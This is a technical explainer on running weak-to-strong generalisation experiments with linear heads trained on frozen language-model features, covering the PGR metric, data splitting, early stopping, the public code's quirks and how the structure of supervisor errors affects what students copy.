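# Linear heads on frozen language-model features as a cheap way to study weak-to-strong generalisation

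## Weak-to-strong experiments and the version with a frozen student

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable model (the student) on answers from a less capable one (the supervisor), then check whether the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They hoped to see the student outperform its supervisor, and called this effect weak-to-strong generalisation. In their main experiments they retrained whole language models. Another version needs much less compute because it leaves the student unchanged after pretraining, the long first phase of training on large amounts of text, and trains only a small classifier on top of it.

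Weak-to-strong experiments are motivated by a limitation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to steer language models. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that score well. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge safe or unsafe to run. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls people in this position "weak supervisors". The problem is still open. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believed in September 2026 that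 no lab had sufficiently solved alignment and monitoring.

In 2023 nobody could study people supervising a broadly superhuman system, because no such system existed. The researchers instead had a small model stand in for the people and a larger model stand in for the superhuman system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same substitution. It is practical because it works with any pair of models and needs no human labellers, who would slow the work down.

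### Three models and one number

The researcher picks a task with known answers, such as deciding whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct, and trains three models on it.

The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model that learns the task from correct labels on one part of the data. It then predicts answers for a second, unseen part, and these predictions are the weak labels. The second part has to be unseen because the supervisor might have memorised the answers to its training examples, which would make its labels more accurate than its real ability allows. The strong student is a larger pretrained model that trains only on the weak labels. The strong ceiling is a second copy of the larger pretrained model, trained in the same way as the student but on correct labels. Its accuracy is an estimate of what the larger model can do with good supervision.

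The researcher scores all three on the same test examples against correct answers, which are available only because the experiment uses tasks that people can already grade. In the situation that motivates the work, there would be no correct answers, so nobody could train the ceiling.

The student is trained to match the weak labels, errors included, and Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data this should produce perfect imitation and no gain over the supervisor. The student could still beat its supervisor because a large pretrained model may already represent the distinction that the task requires. In that case the labels only need to identify the distinction, and quite faulty labels can do that. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a model that starts at 60% accuracy, learns from a supervisor at 70% and finishes at 75%. It proposes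 that complementary knowledge explains this result. The two models get different examples right, so the larger one can learn the task from its supervisor and still use knowledge that the supervisor lacks.

The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Each term is a score against correct labels, usually accuracy. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test examples right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The student gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. PGR can also fall outside this range. In the same example, a student at 55% would have a PGR of −0.25.

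PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gain is. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, though a one-point gain may be noise. The ratio depends on the ceiling too. If the supervisor stays at 60% and the student at 70%, lowering the ceiling from 80% to 75% raises the PGR to 0.67 even though the student hasn't improved. This matters when the student is frozen, because a more restricted way of training can lower the ceiling as well as the student's accuracy. The three accuracies are therefore worth checking alongside the PGR.

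### Which weights change

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer transforms them using its weights, which are numbers set during training. The lists a layer produces are its activations. By the final layer, the last token's list can carry information about all the text before it. Normally, a matrix called the unembedding layer then converts that list into a score for every possible next token.

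A yes-or-no task doesn't need a score for every token. For such tasks Burns and colleagues removed the unembedding layer and put a linear head with two outputs in its place. A linear head is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each number in the activation list by a weight of its own, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For two classes one can write it as

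p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of d activations, w holds d weights, b is a single offset, and σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Geometrically, the head draws one flat boundary through the space of activations and calls everything on one side "yes".

Full fine-tuning trains the head and every layer beneath it. For each batch of examples, the training procedure computes how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly. The activations for a given sentence therefore change during training, and the network can change how it represents the text to suit the task.

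In a head-only run, the pretrained weights stay fixed. The researcher passes each example through the network once and stores the resulting activations, which are the frozen features. The head, often called a "linear probe" in the literature, then trains on these features without using the network again. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a standard recipe that takes the last token's activations at every layer, splits the examples four to one into training and test sets, and fits a separate linear classifier for each layer. Its analysis relies mainly on the final layer. If the feature vector x has 4,000 entries, the head has 4,001 adjustable numbers, while the network may have billions.

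A fully fine-tuned student and a head-only student can have the same architecture, including the head. Training updates all the weights in the fully fine-tuned student, but only the head's weights in the head-only student.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) falls between full fine-tuning and training a head on frozen features. It is easy to mistake for a frozen method because it keeps the original weight matrix W fixed. But it adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Because the additions are inside the layers, they change the activations, and any stored features are out of date after the first training step. A LoRA run is therefore a light form of fine-tuning, not a head-only run. Burns and colleagues tried LoRA in the hope that it would discourage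 the student from imitating weak labels, but found no improvement at any rank they tested.

| Method | Pretrained layers | Linear head | Stored features stay valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only run | Fixed | Trains | Yes |
| LoRA | Original matrices fixed; small additions train | Trains | No |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights train | Trains | No |

Freezing the student also makes it much easier to analyse. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels, a class that includes linear heads fitted to frozen features with squared error. The weak labels can be written as y = f + e, where f is the correct values and e is the supervisor's errors. Fitting the head amounts to multiplying y by a matrix H that depends only on the features, so the student's fitted predictions are Hf + He. If the features can express the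 correct answers, Hf stays close to f. He keeps the errors that the features express well and largely loses those they cannot express, which is one way for a student to beat its supervisor without any change inside the network.

By the same algebra, training once on the average of two supervisors' labels gives the same student as training on each set separately and averaging the predictions. Li and Cai point out that nonlinear fine-tuning breaks this property, as does retuning the training settings for each set of labels. The property also doesn't hold exactly for logistic regression, another common way to fit a head. Still, there is no comparably simple result for a network whose features change during training.

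### The original results, and where the analogy is weak

The main results of 2023 all come from fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 natural language processing (NLP) datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% when the student was one of the largest models. On chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, and fell as the student grew. In reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person preferred, students usually recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than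 20%. This result is discouraging because reward modelling is the step of RLHF that depends directly on human judgement.

These figures are for plain training on weak labels, and better methods can raise them. A confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the NLP tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. However, no method that Burns and colleagues tried worked in every setting, and *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still describes weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the gap.

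In the more recent *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters with one of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same data. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added half a point, which was within the noise. The small experiments were fine-tuning runs, so the failure isn't specific evidence about linear heads, but it does show that a large gain in a small experiment can disappear in a production system.

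Burns and colleagues also name two ways the analogy may make the results look too good. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that future systems will probably be very good at predicting what a human judge would say, including the mistakes, whereas today's strong models have had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be easier to avoid in the experiment than it will be later. When the researchers wrote the weak label into every prompt, which made copying trivial, the average PGR of plain fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

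Their other concern is pretraining leakage. A strong model's pretraining text already contains examples of people doing many of the test tasks, or similar ones. But a superhuman system may have abilities that no text demonstrated, and those could be harder to draw out. As a partial check, Burns and colleagues used image models that had seen no classification labels in pretraining, and the students still did substantially better than their supervisor.

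The students in that check were linear heads on frozen features. Burns and colleagues also ran head-only experiments on language tasks, and reported trends qualitatively similar to those of full fine-tuning. A frozen student can use only the distinctions that its features already express in linear form, while full fine-tuning can reshape the features, for better or worse, in response to the weak labels. It is therefore not obvious how closely head-only runs match full fine-tuning in which students improve on their supervisors and by how much. A second question is which experiments become practical because head-only runs are faster. Wen and colleagues allowed up to two hours for each fine-tuning run on a fairly small student. A researcher who can fit a head to stored features in a fraction of that time can vary supervisors, datasets and random seeds on a scale that fine-tuning would rarely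 permit.

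## Running one experiment, step by step

A complete head-only experiment fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
examples   = balance(yes_no_examples(dataset))
A, B, V, T = split(examples, keep_together = same question)

supervisor = train(small_model, A.text, A.correct)
for part in B, V, T:
    part.weak = supervisor.probability_of_yes(part.text)
    part.x    = strong_model.activations(part.text, layer, token)

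scale B.x, V.x and T.x by the mean and spread of B.x

student = fit_head(B.x, B.weak,    stop_on = V.weak)
ceiling = fit_head(B.x, B.correct, stop_on = V.correct)

w, s, c   = accuracy of supervisor, student, ceiling on T.correct
PGR       = (s - w) / (c - w)
agreement = share of T where student and supervisor answer alike
```

The supervisor trains on part A and the two heads train on part B. The researcher uses part V, the validation set, to decide when to stop training, and part T, the test set, to score the results.

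### From a dataset to yes-or-no examples

SciQ is a convenient dataset of multiple-choice science questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Burns and colleagues converted datasets of this kind by pairing each question with individual answers. Each pair becomes one example, labelled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

If all four question-answer pairs were kept, three quarters of the labels would be 0, and a classifier could score 75% by always predicting 0. Burns and colleagues therefore kept equal numbers of correct and wrong answers for each question. If one class still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they dropped random examples of that class until both classes were the same size. They balanced the test sets too, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on every task.

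### Splitting the data

Burns and colleagues split each dataset evenly between the supervisor and the student. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that repeated the experiments with open models, lists four parts: supervisor training and test sets with correct labels, and student training and validation sets with weak labels. There is no fixed rule for the sizes. More supervisor data makes a better supervisor, and more student data gives the heads more to learn from. In one head-only experiment on SciQ, Burns and colleagues used 10,000 examples for the supervisor and 13,000 for the student.

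Examples that share a question or a passage have to stay in the same part. If a question with its correct answer lands in A and the same question with a wrong answer lands in B, the supervisor has already trained on the correct answer, so the example in B is not really unseen. Shuffling and dividing the questions before writing out the examples avoids this.

### Training the supervisor and saving its labels

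The supervisor can be a linear head on the small model's frozen features, or a small model with all its weights fine-tuned. Burns and colleagues froze both models in their head-only runs. This takes the least compute, and the supervisor and student then differ in their features but not in how they are trained. A fine-tuned supervisor is closer to the main experiments of 2023. It takes more compute, but it only has to be trained once, because its saved labels can be used to train any number of students. However, the fine-tuned small model may outperform a linear head on the larger model, which would leave no gap to recover. The choice of supervisor also changes which mistakes end up in the labels.

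The trained supervisor then labels B, V and T. Its labels on T are used only to measure student-supervisor agreement.

Burns and colleagues kept the labels soft on the NLP tasks. Hardening would turn both 0.55 and 0.99 into 1, discarding the supervisor's uncertainty. That uncertainty is informative because they found weak labels to be typically well calibrated, meaning about 70% of examples labelled 0.7 are "yes". They also tried a cruder way of using it, training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%.

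Hard labels are the natural choice when the labeller gives no probabilities, as with some artificial supervisors. Some standard logistic regression routines accept only hard labels. You can still use soft labels with these routines by entering each example twice, once as "yes" with a weight equal to the soft label and once as "no" with a weight of one minus the soft label. The loss is the same as if the routine accepted soft labels directly.

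### Storing the features

The researcher now runs the strong model over B, V and T, with dropout and any other training-time randomness switched off, and saves the activations, which determine what the heads can learn.

Features from the middle of the network may suit a task better than those from the final layer, which feeds directly into the prediction of the next token. The main reason to use the final layer is that a fine-tuned classifier has its head there too. EleutherAI used layer 16 of the 32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B because it gave slightly better results than layers near either end. A single forward pass can save features from several layers, so the researcher can choose a layer later, as long as the choice is based on validation data.

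Most recipes take the activations at the last token, which can reflect the whole text. The result then depends on how the text ends, so every example should follow the same template, such as "Q: [question] A: [answer]". Other options are to average the activations over all tokens or to learn a weighted average. In a post on attention probes, which learn such weights, EleutherAI describes an earlier study in which last-token heads did worse than every method that combined tokens. EleutherAI used different datasets and warns against comparing its results directly with that study's, so it is safest to try both the last token and a combination of tokens on the task at hand.

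Some features vary over a much wider range than others. A feature with a wide range needs only a small weight to affect the prediction, so a penalty on large weights, which the next step may include, would barely affect it. Subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation puts all features on the same scale. Both numbers should be computed from B alone, since using T would let information about the test set into training.

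### Fitting the two heads

For an example with soft label q and predicted probability p, a head with an L2 penalty minimises

loss = −average[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when p equals q. The second, the L2 penalty, grows with the squares of the weights, and λ sets its strength. The ceiling uses the same loss with correct labels, so q is always 0 or 1.

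The penalty matters because feature vectors are long. A head with 4,000 features can usually reproduce any set of hard labels on 3,000 examples exactly, including the wrong labels. A larger λ keeps the weights small, which favours directions that separate many examples over quirks of a few. EleutherAI set the penalty to 0.01, but the effect of that value depends on how the features are scaled and how the software defines the penalty, so it is better to try several values and keep the one whose head best predicts the weak labels on V.

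A shallow head, such as a network with one small hidden layer, can draw curved boundaries. This may raise the ceiling if the features encode the answer non-linearly, but it also makes it easier for the student to fit the supervisor's mistakes. A shallow head's result depends on its random starting weights, whereas logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution that every complete run should reach. EleutherAI also tried k-nearest neighbours, which has no weights and gives a new example the average weak label of the 50 closest training examples. The student and ceiling need the same type of head, the same features and the same examples. Otherwise the PGR reflects differences in method as well as in labels.

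For their head-only runs, Burns and colleagues froze all the weights of both the weak and the strong models and trained new linear heads with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They used a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 128, no weight decay and 200 epochs, for weak and strong models alike. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and weight decay is a steady shrinking of the weights that works much like an L2 penalty. They stopped early on the basis of agreement with the weak labels on the validation set. Without a penalty, early stopping was the main protection against overfitting. Their fine-tuning recipe for the NLP tasks looks quite different:

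| Setting | Head-only runs | Fine-tuning runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the head | New head | Unembedding weights of the tokens "0" and "1" |
| Epochs | 200 | 2 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 |
| Early stopping | Agreement with weak labels on validation data | Accuracy against weak labels on validation data |

On 10,000 examples, the head-only recipe allows about 15,600 updates and the fine-tuning recipe 625. The larger number is practical because each update to a head involves only a few thousand weights. A good starting point is more valuable in fine-tuning because there are so few updates. The unembedding weights of "0" and "1" provide one, since the pretrained model already uses them to score those two tokens.

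### Stopping without the correct answers

As training goes on, the student fits the weak labels more closely, including their mistakes. Its accuracy against the correct answers may therefore rise and then fall. Burns and colleagues saw this in fine-tuning when the student was much larger than its supervisor, and the fall could begin well before the end of the first epoch.

Choosing the version of the student that was most accurate during training requires correct labels, which nobody has in the situation the experiment imitates. Burns and colleagues describe this as cheating and measured how much it inflates the result. In their NLP fine-tuning runs, using correct labels to decide when to stop gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than using weak labels to decide. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling at 80%, those 10 points would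 equal 2 points of accuracy. In reward modelling, stopping based on correct labels gave a PGR around 5 points higher than training to the end.

Some of this gain may be luck, because the best of many test scores tends to be one that noise has raised. Burns and colleagues note that their best accuracies may be slightly too high for this reason. A head tested after each of 200 epochs gives 200 scores to choose from. But a head has far fewer weights than a whole network and may overfit less, so the fine-tuning figures are only a rough guide to the size of the error in a head-only run.

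Stopping on weak labels is legitimate because the supervisor can label a validation set without help. It catches a head that memorises individual labels, since those are no use on unseen examples, but it does not catch systematic mistakes. If the supervisor wrongly accepts every long answer, a student that learns to do the same will also agree with it more on V. This may be why stopping on weak labels gained only about 5 of the possible 15 points. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the confidence loss reduced the advantage of stopping on correct labels over stopping on weak ones from 15 points to roughly 5.

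Choosing a layer, a penalty or a type of head by its test accuracy is another form of the same mistake. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked results against correct answers while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they held out their largest model and about half of the NLP tasks throughout the project. In a head-only study, researchers can likewise choose the setup on a few datasets and report results on others.

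### Scoring

PGR is usually computed from accuracy, but EleutherAI computed it from ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. AUC does not depend on the score threshold separating "yes" from "no", so a student that ranks examples well but predicts "yes" too often loses accuracy without losing AUC. PGRs computed from the two measures are therefore not comparable. EleutherAI also left out four of its 25 datasets because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999, leaving almost no gap to recover.

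### The public code

Burns and colleagues released code that runs weak-to-strong experiments on five text datasets with GPT-2 and Qwen models. According to its documentation, the code is not well tested and does not exactly match the paper's settings, but it gives qualitatively similar results when using large gaps in model size and several random seeds.

The language-model scripts have a head-only option, `linear_probe`, which is off by default. With the option on, the network still computes the final layer's activations at the last token, but the code detaches them from the gradient calculation, so training changes only the head. The head has two outputs and no offset b, and its weights start at zero. In a sweep, the option applies to the supervisor, student and ceiling together. To train a head on labels from a fine-tuned supervisor, the user therefore has to give the student script the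 location of the saved labels directly.

Switching the option on does not reproduce the paper's head-only recipe. The scripts do not store features, so the strong model runs again in every epoch and the option saves much less compute than it could. The scripts also have no validation set or early stopping, and they keep the fine-tuning defaults of 2 epochs and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.00005. Adam typically changes a weight by at most about the learning rate in each update, so a weight that starts at zero can reach only about 0.006 after 625 updates at the lowest rate, compared with about 15 under the paper's recipe. The head will therefore probably be undertrained. The user can set the paper's values by hand, but training for 200 epochs then requires 200 passes through the strong model.

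A few other details can distort results. The scripts split examples at random, without keeping those that share a passage together, and they do not balance BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The main sweep trains the ceiling on one half of the data and the student on the other, so they differ in both examples and labels. An older script in the repository makes a cleaner comparison by training both on the same half. The code also pads short texts with zeros and finds the last token by counting the tokens whose id is not 0. In GPT-2's vocabulary, 0 is also the id of the exclamation mark, so in a text with three exclamation marks the code takes the features from three tokens too early. A frozen network cannot adapt to this error, as a fine-tuned one partly can.

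The image script in the same repository is a better template. It runs the strong model once, stores the features, and trains one head on soft weak labels and another on correct labels. It also reports student-supervisor agreement after each epoch. For the larger of its two students, Burns and colleagues' documentation lists accuracies of 56.6% for the supervisor, 66.6% for the student and 74.0% for the ceiling, a PGR of 0.57. Their paper lists 56.6%, 64.2% and 74.9% for the same models, a PGR of 0.42. Most of the difference in PGR comes from a gap of about two points in the student's accuracy, so a small discrepancy in PGR does not indicate a faulty installation.

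EleutherAI's w2s code covers more datasets and fine-tunes with LoRA by default, so its standard student is not head-only. It can also fit logistic regression or nearest neighbours to the strong model's activations. It saves those activations, the supervisor's predictions and the ceiling's results in a shared folder for later experiments to reuse. Anyone who changes either model needs to change the folder too, or the new run may load the old files. Wen and colleagues have also published the code for their automated experiments.

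### Common errors and how they show

The supervisor trained on neither B nor T, so its accuracy should be about the same on both. If it is clearly more accurate on B, then B probably overlaps with A, the supervisor's training data. Leakage between B and T is harder to detect because it can raise the accuracy of both the student and the ceiling, leaving a normal-looking PGR. The reliable check is to count the questions and passages that occur in both parts.

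On an imbalanced dataset, a model can have high accuracy but an AUC near 0.5, or give one answer far more often than the other. The confidence loss can also fail, because its original version sets the threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", even if the true share is 80%. Burns and colleagues reported poor results from related losses on highly imbalanced data.

A researcher who looks only at PGR can easily miss a supervisor that beats the ceiling. Suppose a fine-tuned supervisor scores 75%, a head-only student 74.5% and a head-only ceiling 74%. The student is worse than its supervisor, but the PGR is 0.5, which looks respectable, because its numerator and denominator are both negative. Burns and colleagues' plotting notebook leaves such pairs out of the PGR calculation. They still belong in a table of results, with the three accuracies and no PGR, because omitting them would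 hide how often the larger model had no advantage.

An under-regularised head agrees with almost all the weak labels on B but noticeably fewer on V. A larger λ or earlier stopping should close most of that gap. High agreement on T points to another problem. If the supervisor is right on 70% of test examples and the student agrees with it on 85%, the two must share a mistake on at least 15% of the examples, which is half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in their fine-tuned students and took it as a sign that the students were copying errors. The student repeats these errors on examples it was not trained on, so it has learned a pattern in them, which a stronger penalty may not remove.

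## Choosing the supervisor and the kind of mistakes it makes

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students if they get different examples wrong, because a student can repeat a mistake on new examples only if its features predict the mistake. With frozen features, a researcher can build a supervisor whose mistakes the student can copy perfectly, or one whose mistakes the student cannot predict at all.

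### Three kinds of weak label on one dataset

Burns and colleagues extracted features for SciQ, a set of science questions, from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. They trained each weak supervisor as a linear head on only the first k features, and each student as a linear head on more of the same features, up to the full set. A student can therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly by using the supervisor's weights on the first k features and zero on the rest. A larger k gives a better supervisor, so one stored set of features can provide supervisors of different strengths.

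The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples with correct labels, then gave hard labels to the other 13,000 for the students to train on. All the heads were logistic regressions with scikit-learn's default settings, which include a light L2 penalty.

The students barely improved on these supervisors. The students also agreed with the supervisors on far more test examples than the supervisors got right, so they were copying errors. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because of the limited data and the penalty.

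The researchers then replaced each supervisor's mistakes with random ones. They started with the correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

In a third version, they randomly flipped varying shares of the 300-feature supervisor's hard labels. A student with all the features returned to roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, filtering out the random flips but keeping the supervisor's own mistakes. The experiment covers only one dataset and one source of features, but simple algebra predicts all three results.

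### Why random mistakes disappear and copyable ones stay

Write the correct label as y = +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and suppose each label is flipped with probability η, independently of everything else. A fraction 1 − η of the labels keep their sign and a fraction η reverse it, so for examples with features x

E[noisy label | x] = (1 − η)E[y | x] − ηE[y | x] = (1 − 2η)E[y | x]

If each ±1 label is flipped with the same probability η, the average label among similar examples is multiplied by 1 − 2η. When η is below 1/2, this factor is positive, so the averages shrink but keep their signs, and the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the correct ones. For example, if 90 of 100 similar examples are "yes" and η is 0.3, about 66 of the noisy labels will be "yes". Fitting a linear head with squared error to the expected noisy labels gives the same weights as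 fitting it to the correct labels, multiplied by 1 − 2η.

Suppose the student's features include all of the supervisor's. With soft labels, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the student's probability equals the supervisor's on every example, which the student can achieve. With hard labels, the supervisor's boundary fits every label, and any boundary that classifies some examples differently fits worse. Given unlimited weak labels and no penalty, the student therefore copies the supervisor, and its PGR is 0.

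A small case shows how far apart the two outcomes can be. Let each example have three independent features, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let the correct answer be the sign of their sum. A head on all three features can reach 100%, which is the ceiling. A supervisor that uses only the first feature is wrong when the other two both oppose it, which happens a quarter of the time, so its accuracy is 75%. With unlimited weak labels, the results are:

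| Weak labels | Label accuracy | Student accuracy | PGR | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 75% | 75% | 0 | 100% |
| Correct answers, 25% flipped at random | 75% | 100% | 1 | 75% |
| First feature only, then 20% flipped at random | 65% | 75% | 0.29 | 80% |

In the last row, the whole PGR of 0.29 comes from removing the random flips. The student has corrected none of the mistakes caused by using a single feature. A respectable PGR can therefore result from noise in the weak labels alone.

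Real datasets are finite, which weakens both extremes. Flipping a fraction η of the labels at random shrinks the signal by a factor of 1 − 2η but leaves the scatter in the data about as large, so a head needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples to reach the same precision. That is 4 times as many at 75% accuracy and 25 times at 60%. By this rough count, 13,000 labels at 60% accuracy give about the same precision as 520 correct ones, which is few for a head with thousands of weights.

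The flips also have to affect both classes equally. If 40% of "yes" labels become "no" and no "no" labels change, a group of examples needs to be more than 83% truly "yes" for most of its weak labels to be "yes". The student will then answer "no" too often, which lowers its accuracy more than its AUC.

A student that could copy its supervisor doesn't always do so on finite data. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) analyse a linear student that can represent its supervisor exactly and fits all the weak labels with the smallest possible weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, the student can approach perfect accuracy even when the supervisor is barely better than guessing. The student needs many more weak labels than the supervisor had correct ones, and its features must emphasise the correct distinction more strongly than the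 supervisor's do. In the SciQ experiment, both models used the same features from the same network, so the student's features had no such advantage. The proof also assumes idealised, normally distributed features, so it shows that large gains are possible in the nested case, but not that they are common.

### Measuring what the student copied

Student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which the two give the same answer, becomes much more informative when the researcher uses correct labels to split it in two. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, r the agreement on examples the supervisor gets right, and m the agreement on examples it gets wrong. On a yes-or-no task, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so

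student accuracy − w = (1 − w)(1 − m) − w(1 − r)

The first term is the share of examples on which the student corrects its supervisor, and the second is the share on which it makes a new mistake.

Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate, and the student is right on 95% of the examples the supervisor gets right (r) and wrong on 80% of the examples the supervisor gets wrong (m). The student then corrects 6% of all examples and spoils 3.5%, so its accuracy is 72.5%. Another student with r at 85% and m at 57% has almost the same accuracy, 72.4%, but it corrects about 13% of all examples and spoils 10.5%. The first student is mostly copying the supervisor, so the researcher might try a confidence loss or a supervisor that makes different mistakes. The second gets many examples wrong that its supervisor got right, which suggests too little data or a poor choice of layer.

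In the three-feature case, the student trained on randomly flipped labels agrees with every correct label and no wrong one, while the student that copies the first feature agrees with every label, right or wrong. Real students fall between the two. In the fine-tuning runs of Burns and colleagues, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though larger networks have more capacity to fit those errors. The confidence loss lowered agreement further, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. In a few settings, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor.

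A narrow disagreement lowers agreement as much as a confident one. Misfit, a related measure, is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions, and under some conditions it gives a lower bound on the student's gain.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Most supervisors make mistakes that are neither random nor perfectly copyable. Li and Cai give a two-dimensional example of how much the kind of mistake can matter for a linear student. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both versions of the example, but the student's error is 3 if the largest component of the supervisors' errors lies outside what the student's features can express, and 6 if it lies inside. They also simulated a group of supervisors and ranked them by accuracy and by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34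 when they had structure. These are constructed examples, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is a poor guide to a supervisor's value in practice.

Burns and colleagues tested patterned errors on real language tasks with fine-tuned students. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak supervisor. They placed the errors on random examples, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, or on examples chosen by the strong ceiling's confidence. Generalisation varied widely between these sets. Students learned to copy errors on the longest prompts much faster than they learned to copy a weak model's errors, but with random errors they often kept improving throughout training.

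A linear head may react differently, because flipping the labels of long prompts is not a simple preference for length. One rule flips the labels of the longest 20% of prompts, while another labels the longest 40% "yes" regardless of the answer. If half the answers are "yes" and length is unrelated to the answer, both rules produce labels that are 80% accurate. Suppose the student's features encode the correct answer and the length as separate numbers, with no feature that combines them.

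With the flipping rule, long prompts are still half "yes" and half "no", so length alone doesn't predict the label. A head fitted with squared error treats the flips like random noise and can reach a PGR of 1. The "long means yes" rule makes length predictive, and the best linear fit becomes 0.6y + L, where y is the correct answer (1 for "yes", −1 for "no") and L is 1 for long prompts and 0 for short ones. For a long prompt whose correct answer is "no", this gives −0.6 + 1 = 0.4. Because the result is positive, the student answers "yes", so it repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes and the PGR is 0.

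A linear head on frozen features can learn the flipping rule only if pretraining has already produced a feature that combines length with correctness, whereas fine-tuning could build that feature. An experimenter who wants the head to pick up a bias should therefore use a rule that consistently pushes labels towards one answer.

In the most extreme case, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into every prompt, and the average PGR of plain fine-tuning fell to 0.002. The confidence loss raised it only to 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. Adding the weak label to the stored features as one extra number has much the same effect in a head-only run. This is a useful test of the code, because a lightly penalised student should then copy its supervisor, giving a PGR of about 0.

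### Mistakes that people make

Because the weak supervisor stands in for people, the most relevant errors are human ones. To collect some, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, had paid workers answer 1,000 instructions under time pressure, in one to two minutes each. One worker, asked to explain the machine-learning method random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. The researchers then fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on the answers. When workers later compared the human answers with the model's, they preferred the model's with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of questions, so the model improved on at least some of its training data.

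Ye and colleagues also used small language models to simulate unreliable people, both for writing answers and for comparing them. The results with real workers most resembled the simulation in which the written answers were unreliable but the comparisons were accurate. This suggests that, at least on these fairly easy instructions, a small model can reasonably stand in for hurried writers but not for hurried judges. The researchers caution that people who lack time may make different mistakes from people who lack ability, and the second group matters for supervising a superhuman system.

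*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes human supervisors whose mistakes are closer to those caused by a lack of ability, on a task where pretrained models are far better than people. Five annotators got 60% of the test examples right, while a model given correct labels reached 80%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels failed to bring out its full ability. This is only weak evidence that human mistakes are especially easy to copy, because the prompts drew on just 48 labelled examples and the labels were 53.8% accurate. Random errors at that rate would also have left almost no signal.

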